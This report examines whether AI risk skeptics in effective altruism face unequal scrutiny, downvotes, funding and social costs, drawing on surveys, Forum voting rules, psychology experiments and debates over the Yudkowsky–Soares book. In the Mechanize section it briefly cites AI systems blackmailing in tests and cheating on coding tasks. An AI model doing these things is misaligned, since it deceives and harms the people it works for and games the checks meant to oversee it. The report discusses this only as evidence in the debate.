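# Are AI risk skeptics treated unfairly in effective altruism? The claims and the evidence

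## The dispute, and how standing and money are given out in effective altruism

Effective altruism is a social movement, and a set of ideas, about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with people's money and time. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, and its members first became known for giving to cheap, well-tested health programmes in poor countries. Some members pledge part of their income, and others choose careers by how much good they expect to do. Members hold much of their debate on the Effective Altruism Forum ("the Forum"), a public site run by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

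Artificial intelligence became a main cause in effective altruism because of an argument about how much is at stake. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so such a disaster would affect every later generation as well as the present one. Members who give weight to those generations concluded that even a small reduction in this risk could do more good than most other charitable work. Many came to see AI systems that are more capable than people and pursue aims nobody intended as the most likely source of such a disaster. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk.

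By the 2024 survey, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty as a top priority. *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) had about 1,850 responses. About 35% of respondents called AI risk the top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty, and about 70% rated each cause as a top or near-top priority. These figures don't show how many respondents are skeptics. A member can think an AI catastrophe improbable and still rank it first because so much would be lost, or think it likely but doubt that donations will help.

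Funding has shifted toward AI faster than opinion has. The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 giving across all causes at just over $1 billion, so roughly a third went to AI that year. For comparison, GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, expects $175 million from the same funder in 2026.

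Some members think this shift is based on a mistake, and some of them say the movement treats them unfairly for saying so. They say they face downvotes and a higher standard of proof, and risk losing friendships, grants and jobs. Others respond that skeptical posts get plenty of readers, upvotes and even prize money, and that the harsh replies are responses to weak arguments.

### Who counts as a skeptic

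In this report, an AI risk skeptic is someone who thinks the existential risk from AI is very small, or much smaller than people in effective altruism commonly believe. Leaders of AI safety organisations often put the risk this century in the tens of percent, so someone who puts it at 1% counts as a skeptic in effective altruism, though many other groups would consider that person an alarmist.

People in the debate often lump this group together with two others. People in the first doubt near-term artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They may think the danger is grave but decades away. People in the second accept some risk but reject the usual arguments for it or the usual policies against it. The EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* page, which lists posts that users have filed under that topic, mixes all three. It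 includes a €10,000 bet that AI will not kill everyone by the end of 2027, a discussion of whether scaling up current methods leads to AGI, and a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic argument for doom.

Grouping these kinds of skepticism together distorts the evidence in both directions. If readers applaud a post that refutes one bad argument for AI risk, that tells us little about how they would treat its author for concluding that the whole cause deserves no money. Irritation with someone who says AGI is fifty years away is equally poor evidence of how people respond to low estimates of the risk. Doubts about timing need not threaten the funders' priorities either. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving considers most of its work worth doing even if AGI takes a long time, but also thinks that those who expected it soon look increasingly right.

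### Four claims that evidence could settle

The claim that AI risk skeptics are treated unfairly is too vague to test. It combines four claims, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

The claim that skeptics face a higher evidential bar is a claim of asymmetric scrutiny, meaning that members check one side's arguments, evidence or motives harder than the other's when their quality is the same. The cleanest test would be to give readers two arguments with the same flaw and opposite conclusions, and see whether they catch the flaw equally often. Without such a test, one can look for cases where readers excused a gap in an argument for high risk but criticized the same gap in an argument for low risk. If readers are just as hard on weak arguments for high risk, that would count against the claim. Failure to persuade doesn't by itself show unequal scrutiny, because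 a reader who starts out confident that the risk is high will reasonably need more evidence to end up at a low estimate.

LessWrong is a sister site of the Forum with many shared users and a heavy focus on AI. In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, the site's team responds to users who suspect that they lose points for dissent. The team's impression is that good contrarian posts usually do very well, while weak contrarian posts lose points and weak posts that agree with the consensus gain a few. This impression comes from daily moderation, not a count. If the Forum follows the same pattern, mediocre posts are treated worse when they dissent, while excellent posts are treated roughly equally whichever side they take. Anyone who examines only the best-known skeptical posts would then miss the difference.

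The second claim is that skeptics get voted down. Low scores for skeptical posts would support this only if they were lower than the scores of posts of similar length and care by writers of similar standing, or of the same writer's posts on other subjects. Equal or higher scores would count against it. Comments need a separate check, because different people, in different moods, vote on long essays and on quick replies in heated threads.

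The strongest evidence that skeptics lose funding or work because of their views would be a refused grant, a lapsed contract or a withdrawn offer that the decision-maker linked to those views. A pattern of skeptics faring worse than others with similar records would also support the claim. Evidence against it would include funders who knowingly pay skeptics and employers who hire them after they have made their views public. An organisation that exists to reduce AI risk has an ordinary reason to want staff who believe in the risk, so its rejection of a skeptic is much weaker evidence of unfair treatment than a rejection by an animal welfare charity.

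Social pressure to conform is the hardest of the four to observe, because when it works, people stay silent. Evidence for it would include a gap between what members say anonymously and what they say under their own names, and first-hand reports of friendships that cooled after someone spoke up. The claim would be much weaker if anonymous and signed opinions matched and open skeptics kept their friends and invitations. In the rest of the discussion, "social cost" means a loss of friendship, standing, funding or work that follows from voicing a view.

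Pedersen and Moss found that highly engaged members rate AI risk higher than less engaged members do. Highly engaged members would also give 38.9% of the movement's resources to causes concerned with the long-term future, compared with 29.7% among less engaged members. This gap is nearly useless as evidence of conformity, because a single survey can't distinguish between three possible explanations. Members may feel pressure to agree, people who read more of the arguments may find them convincing, or skeptics may drift away because the movement spends its money on something they think unimportant.

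### How the Forum turns votes into standing

Each post, comment and user on the Forum has a karma score, the net total of weighted up and down votes. Anyone with an account can vote. According to EA Forum's *Vote strength*, a normal vote is worth one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. Users can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, which is worth 1 point for a newcomer, 3 at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000, 13 at 100,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. If five newcomers give a comment a normal upvote and one user with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it, the comment's score is −4, leaving aside the author's own vote.

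Whether weighting votes by karma is a flaw depends on what karma measures. In *Poll*, a 2025 thread on whether vote power should grow with karma, Toby Tremlett of the Forum team defended the weighting, arguing that users with high karma tend to have good taste in Forum content. If he is right, the weighting reduces the influence of poor judgments about content, but it also gives the majority's votes extra weight if users gain karma partly by sharing the majority's outlook.

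Comments have an agreement vote separate from karma, so a reader can reward a well-made comment and still mark it as wrong. *Forum feature update* announced that on new posts the team had merged agreement votes with a set of reactions and removed the strong version of the vote. When a skeptic's comment gets high karma and heavy disagreement, the system is working as its designers hoped. A post's karma does not separate quality from agreement, so a downvote on a post may mean that the reader thinks it is poor or simply disagrees with it.

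Karma also affects whose posts get read. *Follow and filter topics* explains that the traditional front page ranks posts by karma and recency, and by default penalizes those on the topic "Community". In July 2026 the Forum added a second homepage, which *The Featured Page* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced as an experiment. Moderators pick most of its posts. To guard against their own blind spots, they also include nearly every post above 100 karma, though community posts, announcements and a few other types don't qualify this way. An essay arguing that AI risk is tiny can qualify, but one complaining about how people who argue that are treated would probably count as a community post, which moderators would feature only by exception.

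The Forum may automatically restrict how often a user with low recent karma can post or comment, which is called a rate limit. "Recent karma" means the net score of a user's last 20 posts and comments, excluding the user's own votes. The Forum's moderators replaced their own limits with LessWrong's. The thresholds below are those in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* as of January 2025.

| User's record | Minimum number of downvoters | Limit |
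|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | none | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma −1 or lower | none | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, total under 2,000 | none | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1 or lower | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or lower | 4 | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma −15 or lower | 4 | 1 post a week; 1 comment every three days if total karma is 500 or less |
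| Latest post at −15 or lower | 4 | 1 post a week |
| Past month's karma −30 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 comment a week |

If a user's recent and total karma both stay negative, the limit on posts tightens in steps to one every four weeks. Most of the limits that depend on recent karma don't restrict users' comments on their own posts.

The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry person from silencing another, but it helps less than it seems to. A member of the LessWrong team conceded in the discussion below the rules that people who comment a lot have usually collected enough downvoters already, so a single strong downvote can push them over the line. A small group can do this to a newcomer too. If someone has only seven points in total, three normal downvotes and one strong downvote from a user with 10,000 karma remove twelve, which limits the newcomer to one comment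 a day.

The rules are less clear for established users. According to a later edit, the escalating limits apply only to people with negative total karma, but several of the listed thresholds don't include that condition. If the edit is correct, a skeptic with a long and well-received record is almost immune to these limits. The Forum's current settings may also differ from these numbers. Its moderators expected to adjust them, and Etherington (2026) reported in June, in *EA Forum Update*, that the site had begun moving to new code, which would take another 12 to 18 months with less than one full-time engineer.

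### Who pays

A lost grant matters more when there are few other places to apply. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, lists eleven funders of AI safety work. The seven largest by expected giving in 2026 are these, with sums that are often best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
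| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Major donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 |
| SFF | $35M | $30M | Jaan Tallinn |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

The $400 million for Coefficient Giving exceeds the funder's own figure because it covers public grants from two funds, while the funder's figure covers a narrower portfolio. Based on the sum of the digest's rows, Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of the money in 2025 and should supply about 56% in 2026. These shares are approximate because funders also give to one another, so some dollars are counted twice. Funding is becoming less concentrated, though from a very high starting point, and some of the new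 money comes from bodies outside the movement, such as the OpenAI Foundation.

An independent writer or researcher would more likely turn to the smaller funders on the list. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but it is in transition and may pay late. Manifund has about $6 million a year and lets individual grantmakers decide on their own. It publishes everything, so it is one of the few places where an outsider could check how skeptics fare.

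Such a check is difficult at the top because of how grantees are chosen. *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds its AI safety grantees through its own research, not through applications. A skeptic whom nobody approaches therefore has no rejection to show, and cannot know whether the reason was their views, their work or that they weren't well known. Individual judgement also matters a lot, because a typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

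The same funder pays for global health and farm animal welfare, and is expanding both. A skeptic who works on malaria or caged hens may therefore depend indirectly on an organisation whose largest new commitments are to AI. This gives skeptics a reason to be careful about what they say in public, whether or not any grantmaker has ever held their views against them.

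## The case that skeptical arguments are held to a higher standard

Readers can hold an argument to a higher standard by demanding more evidence for it, looking harder for its mistakes, or being quicker to suspect its author's motives. Someone demands unequal evidence when they ask a skeptic for data showing that advanced AI will be safe, then accept a thought experiment from a writer who predicts disaster. Unequal effort is harder to spot, because the reader may treat every flaw they find in the same way. They find more flaws on one side because they recheck the premises when they dislike a conclusion, but not when they already agree with it. Unequal suspicion of motives means asking who pays the skeptic without asking who pays the writer who predicts disaster.

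Effective altruists call unequal demands for evidence "isolated demands for rigor", a name that comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 Slate Star Codex post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*. He imagines a "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. Economists who favour the policy bring a study that is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the czar asks for 1%. Five years later they meet that standard, and he objects that the study only shows a correlation. They run a randomized trial across the countries of the world, and he worries that other teams ran trials they never published. Then an opposing team reports a nonsignificant trend in six restaurants in Ohio, and the czar declares the debate over.

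Any careful scientist might raise each of the czar's objections, but the czar reveals his bias by dropping them all for the six restaurants. Alexander doesn't object to people who are strict about everything. For example, he accepts the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about IQ because Shalizi is just as hard on other statistics.

There is also a decent reason to ask more of arguments for reassurance than of arguments for alarm. If a false alarm wastes money and false reassurance kills everyone, it makes sense to act on a fairly weak argument for danger and to want a strong argument for safety before stopping. But the stakes only affect what to do. They don't make a leap of logic in an alarming essay any smaller, or a vague definition in a skeptical essay any worse. A reader can fairly say "this argument for high risk is poor, and I would still fund the work", but shouldn't let the stakes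 excuse the poor argument. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two critics of how researchers study existential risk, have their own complaint about where the burden of proof falls.

### How unequal checking changes a debate

A hypothetical example shows how much damage unequal scrutiny can do. Suppose skeptics and people who think the risk is high each offer 100 arguments, 30 of them seriously flawed. Readers catch and discard 80% of the flawed skeptical arguments but only 40% of the flawed arguments for high risk. They are left with 6 flawed skeptical arguments and 18 flawed arguments for high risk.

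| | Skeptical arguments | Alarmed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | 100 | 100 |
| Flawed | 30 | 30 |
| Caught and discarded | 24 | 12 |
| Surviving | 76 | 88 |
| Flawed among the survivors | 6 (8%) | 18 (20%) |

A skeptical argument that survives scrutiny is more trustworthy than an alarmed one that does, because it was checked more strictly. The two sides began equal, but a newcomer who counts the surviving arguments will think the alarmed side has the better case, and one who counts the exposed mistakes will think skeptics are twice as careless.

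But fair checking can produce the same public record. Suppose 40 of the skeptical arguments and 20 of the alarmed ones were flawed to begin with, and readers catch 60% of the flawed arguments on each side. They again discard 24 and 12, leaving 76 and 88. This time the newcomer who thinks skeptics are careless is right. So nobody can demonstrate either bias or fairness by pointing out that Forum users have refuted more skeptical posts than alarmed ones. One has to know how good the arguments were before the checking started.

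### Experiments on the same bias in other fields

Psychologists have kept quality the same on both sides by writing the material themselves. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent manuscripts to 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology. All the manuscripts described the same experimental procedure, on whether rewards undermine people's interest in a task. Some reported results that fitted the reviewers' likely views, some reported the opposite, and others had mixed results or none. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated these methods at about 4.2 when the results fitted their likely views and about 2.4 when they contradicted them.

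The manuscripts in Mahoney's study also contained a small, unplanned mistake, which provides even more direct evidence about unequal effort. About 71% of the reviewers who got unwelcome results noticed it, compared with 25% of those who got welcome ones. He had split 75 people among several versions of the manuscript, so each group was small and these percentages could easily have come out quite differently.

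A larger trial found a similar effect, though the bias it tested was a preference for positive findings over null ones, not for the reviewer's own opinion. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, sent reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a made-up paper containing deliberate errors. The treatment made a difference in one version and not in the other. Over 200 reviewers responded. Of those who read the positive version, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% for the other version. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, which is further evidence that people find more mistakes in a paper whose results they like less.

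For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students with firm views on the death penalty, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. The same research design supported deterrence for some students and undermined it for others. Both camps judged the study that agreed with them to be better done and more convincing. After reading both studies, each camp said its original views had become stronger.

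Later work has supported the finding about unfair grading much better than the finding about polarization. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, again found that people preferred evidence that agreed with them. Many also reported that their opinions had hardened, but attitudes measured before and after the reading did not show the same shift. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People who read unwelcome evidence generally moved a little towards it. If effective altruists are like these subjects, they will mark a good skeptical argument down unfairly but still be somewhat persuaded by it.

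None of these experiments involved arguments about AI, and extra suspicion of a surprising claim is sometimes justified. An engineer who reads that someone has built a perpetual motion machine is right to look for a hidden power source. But when readers check unsurprising work less carefully, more of its mistakes survive, and the readers then grow more confident because of a record that their own checking has skewed.

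Both camps in the death penalty study were biased. If skeptics also scrutinize opposing arguments more harshly, individual bias alone doesn't explain why scrutiny on the Forum would be lopsided. The most likely explanation is that skeptics are outnumbered. In a hypothetical audience of 100 equally biased readers, 80 think AI risk is high and 20 are skeptics. Each reader has a 2% chance of spotting and reporting a flaw in an argument they disagree with, and a 0.5% chance if they agree. If readers act independently, there is an 82% chance that someone will report a given flaw in a skeptical post, compared with 55% for a post arguing that AI risk is high.

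The gap depends heavily on how many people read the post. With 1,000 readers in the same proportions, somebody will almost certainly report the flaw in either case. Uneven checking should therefore do the most harm in little-read posts, comments and private documents, and the least in famous essays. Even with 1,000 readers, the skeptical post would attract about twice as many critical comments, and its author might well experience that as hostility.

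### Garfinkel's complaint about the classic arguments

Scrutiny can be unequal because people check the popular side too little, as well as because they check skeptics too much. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained of too little checking in an interview published in July 2020 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He criticised the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and related writing, in which an AI system far more capable than anything around it arrives and pursues goals that conflict with ours. Garfinkel thought AI was more likely to improve step by step, which would let people learn from smaller versions of the problem first.

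Garfinkel wasn't clearly an AI risk skeptic in the sense used here. In a question-and-answer thread on the Forum, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he still considered AI safety a high priority. He worried about how the movement had come to believe what it did. On one of his slides, he warned that if people had failed to notice important problems with the classic arguments until recently, they should also doubt their ability to judge the new ones.

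Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, objected that saying or implying that nobody had noticed problems with the classic arguments for AI risk before Garfinkel was unfair to those who had. Dai was pessimistic about AI, but for reasons that those arguments mostly didn't capture. He linked four of his own LessWrong posts and comments pointing out problems with them, and was sure that others had written more. He was glad that Garfinkel's critique was more systematic and prominent.

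Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant to imply that, and that he had mentioned in the interview that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace wrote good critiques more than a decade earlier. This arguably strengthens his complaint. If good criticisms had been available for ten years and many people had only recently become less convinced by the classic arguments, readers had been slow to take the criticisms seriously. Garfinkel also pointed to a 2018 post by Paul Christiano against the idea of a sudden leap in AI. It had changed many minds, and he saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

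When another user asked whether the movement had deferred too much or examined too little, Garfinkel said that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what. He recalled that a few years earlier, people who prioritised the long-term future had felt that AI was by far the most urgent problem, that AGI would probably come soon and suddenly, and that every existing criticism of the classic arguments was weak. He thought that people had deferred to each other too much and should have put more effort into criticising those arguments in the years just after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He didn't think the kinder explanation, that people had responded to new evidence, could account for the whole change in views, because modern machine learning, for instance, had largely overtaken the older style of AI before the book appeared.

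Garfinkel's memory may not be representative, as he said himself. One commenter replied that it mostly didn't match theirs. They recalled hearing from people in the summer of 2017, including staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the Bostrom picture of AI risk. They also thought few individuals had changed their minds, and that newcomers with different views had shifted the average. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. The first commenter also remembered some bizarre deference in 2016 and 2017, when people pored over cryptic second-hand remarks and got excited that unnamed "people at OpenAI" expected AGI soon.

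The exchange supports a narrower charge than the one skeptics usually make. Wei Dai's links show that people worried about AI looked for faults in their own side's arguments, and Christiano's post is another example. But these critics still worried about AI, so their reception is little evidence of how readers treat people who think the risk is tiny.

Garfinkel's own critique also received attention and respect. The interview ran to 158 minutes, and *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* recommended it strongly before answering it with 80 minutes of video. That seems a reasonable way to answer a long, serious argument one disagrees with, though a skeptic might cite it as proof that dissent attracts extra scrutiny. The better evidence for a double standard is that the original arguments received less scrutiny for years. Newer arguments have since faced some. Hear This Idea's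 *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* lists Garfinkel's review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, one of the main later attempts to set out the case for existential risk.

### The Mechanize essay and the demand for evidence

A more recent dispute involves Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who openly oppose the idea that AI will probably kill everyone. They founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied in November 2025, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that the book relies on parables instead of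 data and that its theory can accommodate any observation. Vasco Grilo posted the essay on the Forum in January 2026, where it reached 108 karma.

In the essay, Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of a double standard. They say the two count harmful AI behaviour, such as blackmail in a test or cheating on coding tasks, as evidence of alien drives, but give little weight to friendly behaviour because companies train their systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without some specific sign of it.

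Yudkowsky and Soares have a fair reason to treat the two kinds of behaviour differently. Evidence favours one theory over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Training would make an AI system act friendly whether or not its underlying drives were alien, so friendliness is weak evidence for either theory, while misbehaviour that appears despite training may tell us more. But misbehaviour supports their theory only if it is less likely under the rival one, and Barnett and colleagues argue that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are just what one would expect from a system that had picked up human drives. Good behaviour also can't be dismissed entirely, because if catching an AI system plotting to kill everyone would support the book's theory, then failing to catch one must count against it at least slightly.

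Defenders of the book thought the skeptics were the ones making an isolated demand for rigor. David Manheim objected that the essay dismissed arguments for not being empirical, as if only one kind of evidence counted. Another commenter, nonn, argued that the case for AI risk often has to be logical because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as artificial, although the experiment was only meant to show that it was plausible. That complaint would fit Alexander's Science Czar example quite well, with the skeptics as the czar.

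Barnett and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They say it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence, and ask only for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems. Yet their own case also goes beyond the data, and neither side has the kind of evidence it wants from the other. They argue that people can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear, and their evidence is that language models became easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. None of those systems could have taken over the world, so the trend isn't direct evidence about one that could. Their essay criticises the book for its analogies, but fills this gap with analogies to cars, genetically enhanced humans and the power of Microsoft.

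Tristan Katz, who found the general case for doom rather convincing, thought the book presented it weakly and wanted critics to answer the best version of the argument, wherever it appeared. He pointed out that being human-like wouldn't make a superintelligence safe, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Yarrow Bouchard, a Forum user skeptical of near-term AGI who had encouraged Grilo to post the essay, answered that alien preferences are central to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. She said that an argument without them is a new one, which critics of the book don't have to refute.

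Both had a point. Refuting one book doesn't show that AI risk is low, and anyone who wants to reach that conclusion has to deal with the other arguments. But a skeptic who must answer the best version of every argument has a much bigger job than an author who need only write one book. Katz said that he and some friends had discussed the book, each found flaws in it, and then improved the argument with other ideas. People who want the truth should read this generously more often. But the effort is unequal if readers repair the flaws in alarming arguments and only count the flaws in skeptical ones. We can't tell from Katz's comment whether he did that, though he did ask the Mechanize founders to strengthen the argument before refuting it, as he had done himself.

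### Money and motives

Much of the discussion under the essay was about money. Nick Laing called the founders' arguments reasonable but said he found it hard to read them in good faith when their business model was to speed AI up. He would have been much more open to the same arguments from researchers or philosophers who weren't running such a company. He also disputed the essay's substance, saying the book's evidence was weak but meaningful.

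Bouchard disliked the accusation and applied the same reasoning to MIRI. It paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, she wrote, and both would in all likelihood lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was extremely low. She later clarified that she wasn't accusing either of them of believing in doom for the money. She was asking why readers should suspect only one side of motivated reasoning when people on both sides are paid for their work.

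Thomas Kwa, who had once worked at MIRI, gave the best answer, in a comment that got 37 karma to Laing's 18. He argued that the incentives differ greatly in size. MIRI's salaries are ordinary for the AI industry, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares could plausibly do productive work elsewhere. Donors might also keep paying Yudkowsky if he decided that extinction was unlikely and moved to a less extreme problem. By contrast, Barnett will probably be a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds. Grilo had already replied to Laing that a gamble on enormous wealth may motivate people less than its size suggests. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, as is commonly assumed, a 1% chance of consuming 100 times as much adds about 0.05 units of expected welfare, while a certain doubling adds about 0.69.

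Yudkowsky said that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from MIRI, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He had already redirected MIRI twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who had been funding it to build advanced AI, that it might need to work on safety. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research would probably not finish in time. Both changes could have lost him support, but testing Bouchard's claim would require a move towards thinking the risk small, and neither was that.

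Barnett admitted that the suspicion was more plausible in his case than in Yudkowsky's, because he stood to profit far more. But he said he had formed his main views before he could profit much from them. He pointed to hundreds of comments, tweets, messages and posts since at least 2023 expressing skepticism about arguments for AI risk and proposals to pause AI, and said he had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before Mechanize. He added that if he only wanted money, he could have kept quiet or founded a company that advanced AI under a safety brand.

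The dates are good evidence that the company didn't cause the opinions, but they don't rule out that it affects them now. A founder who began to doubt the plan would have to give up a great deal to act on that doubt, so a stake acquired in 2025 could sustain a view that was honestly formed in 2023. Another commenter, Nick K., argued that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, so Barnett's willingness to make sacrifices for his views shows that he is sincere but doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

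An author's financial stake matters least when readers can check the reasoning themselves. If the comparison between evolution and AI training fails for the reasons the essay gives, it fails regardless of who points that out. The stake matters more when readers have to trust the author's judgement about which studies to mention, which examples are typical, or how likely the undiscussed dangers are. The essay contains plenty of both kinds of claim, and few Forum readers have time to check everything. Laing's caution was a reasonable basis for looking for omissions, but a much weaker one for setting aside arguments he had just called reasonable. Another commenter, fergusq, asked him which parts of the essay he thought motivated reasoning had distorted.

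Laing had earlier told Bouchard that he didn't generally like such accusations but was happy to make them in extreme cases, such as tobacco companies, government propaganda and companies that accelerate AI. Bouchard thought the comparison failed because experts agree that tobacco is harmful and tobacco companies have a documented record of deceit. She argued that applying the same rule to everyone who builds more capable AI without sharing the safety community's outlook would mean dismissing most experts in the field.

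Another user, David T, thought that both sides had a financial reason to believe that AI is enormously important. He saw the real gap as between people with strong views about AI, who could earn a lot on either side, and people with strong views about malaria or factory farming, who couldn't. Barnett believed that money mattered less than the influence of people's peers. If he is right, commenters with friends and colleagues in AI safety also have a motive for finding skeptics unconvincing, one that salary data wouldn't show.

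The thread only partly supports the charge of unequal suspicion. The accusation against the skeptics came within a day, before almost any discussion of their arguments, and a week later Bouchard complained that only one comment had dealt with the essay's substance. There were more detailed replies elsewhere, including the LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, which went through the essay's claims. But users were also willing to question the motives of Yudkowsky, the most famous person on the alarmed side, though only after Bouchard, a skeptic, prompted them by raising the subject of MIRI's pay. They then wrote far more about Yudkowsky's finances than about Mechanize's, and several criticised his salary.

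## The case that skeptics pay in friendships, standing and work

Some skeptics say that doubting AI risk has had worse consequences for them than tiring arguments. Their accounts mix what happened to them, what they feared might happen, and what other people told them in private. Worrying that a funder might take offence can keep someone quiet as effectively as losing a friend, but only the lost friendship is a social harm that has already happened.

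### Pressure to take the risk seriously

The most direct exchange took place on a page of short posts that Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog on the Forum) opened in November 2024. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who seemed to think that effective altruists call the danger uncertain but worryingly high because it sounds better in polite company than "everyone dies". Muehlhauser thought the real disagreement was about how confident anyone can be about technology that people still understand poorly.

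A skeptic who writes as titotal replied that politeness works in the opposite direction. Titotal described "massive social pressure" in effective altruism to take arguments for doom seriously, and said it's not uncommon for people who secretly suspect that it's all nonsense to say something diplomatic about uncertainty and worrying odds. If that's right, some members who sign moderate statements are more skeptical than they admit. But titotal didn't mention a lost friend, job or grant, and the remark about secret doubters was an impression of what other people think.

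Another commenter who leaned towards skepticism hadn't felt this pressure, at least not strongly, and didn't think others had unfairly maligned or censored their views much. The commenter found it unfortunate that people had mostly ignored their arguments, but this happens to most writers and doesn't end friendships.

This commenter may not have been an AI risk skeptic in the sense used here. A user called Linch pointed out that the commenter's estimates of the risk were fairly close to the median, while titotal and Vasco Grilo put it nearer to a person's lifetime chance of dying from a lightning strike. Grilo confirmed that his guess for human extinction over the next ten years was about one in a million. The commenter replied that a risk estimate isn't the only measure of dissent. They would accept a noticeable rise in existential risk in exchange for faster AI progress, and they were largely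 comfortable with humans losing control of the future. Many members would probably find those views harder to accept than a low probability, so the lack of hostility is still informative.

Someone else in the thread suggested that skeptics may soften their views inside the movement while believers soften theirs outside it. There was also a comparison with the minimum wage, in which a group agrees on $15 an hour and members who want $0 or $40 both feel pushed towards the middle. Such pressure is probably ordinary, but it still distorts what members hear from each other, and the group has to work to reduce it. Muehlhauser wanted people who expect everyone to die to make their arguments loudly and repeatedly, and titotal urged people who think the risk is overblown to do the same.

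Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, gave a more specific example when he wrote about his own doubts. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that must all happen for there to be a catastrophe. For example, six steps at 70% each give a total risk of about 12%. Soares had argued that this method is biased. Sempere felt that people in his social circle expected him to treat Soares's objection as decisive, when he wanted to give it some weight and keep calculating. One reader who thought Soares's arguments were good replied that "debunked" was too strong a word for their effect on the method, and congratulated Sempere on resisting if his friends really were pushing him to say it had been debunked.

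William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote in reply to a post about effective altruism's university groups that he too had experienced what felt like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk. He didn't like this about the movement, and his biggest worry about his own beliefs was that he would have held very different ones in a different social environment. Other readers of the post were troubled to learn that organisers felt pressure to produce recruits for AI work, and that intensive events steered students towards a cause instead of teaching them how to choose one.

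MacAskill was safer from punishment than almost anyone in effective altruism, so if he felt the pressure too, it can't come only from fear of losing a grant. He explained it by saying that the movement is trying both to find out what is true and to change the world. To someone who thinks the end of the world is close, a person who disagrees is at best useless and at worst harmful. He thought local groups could make this worse, because an organiser can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. An organiser judged by that count has a reason to lose interest in a bright student who ends up unconvinced, even one they like.

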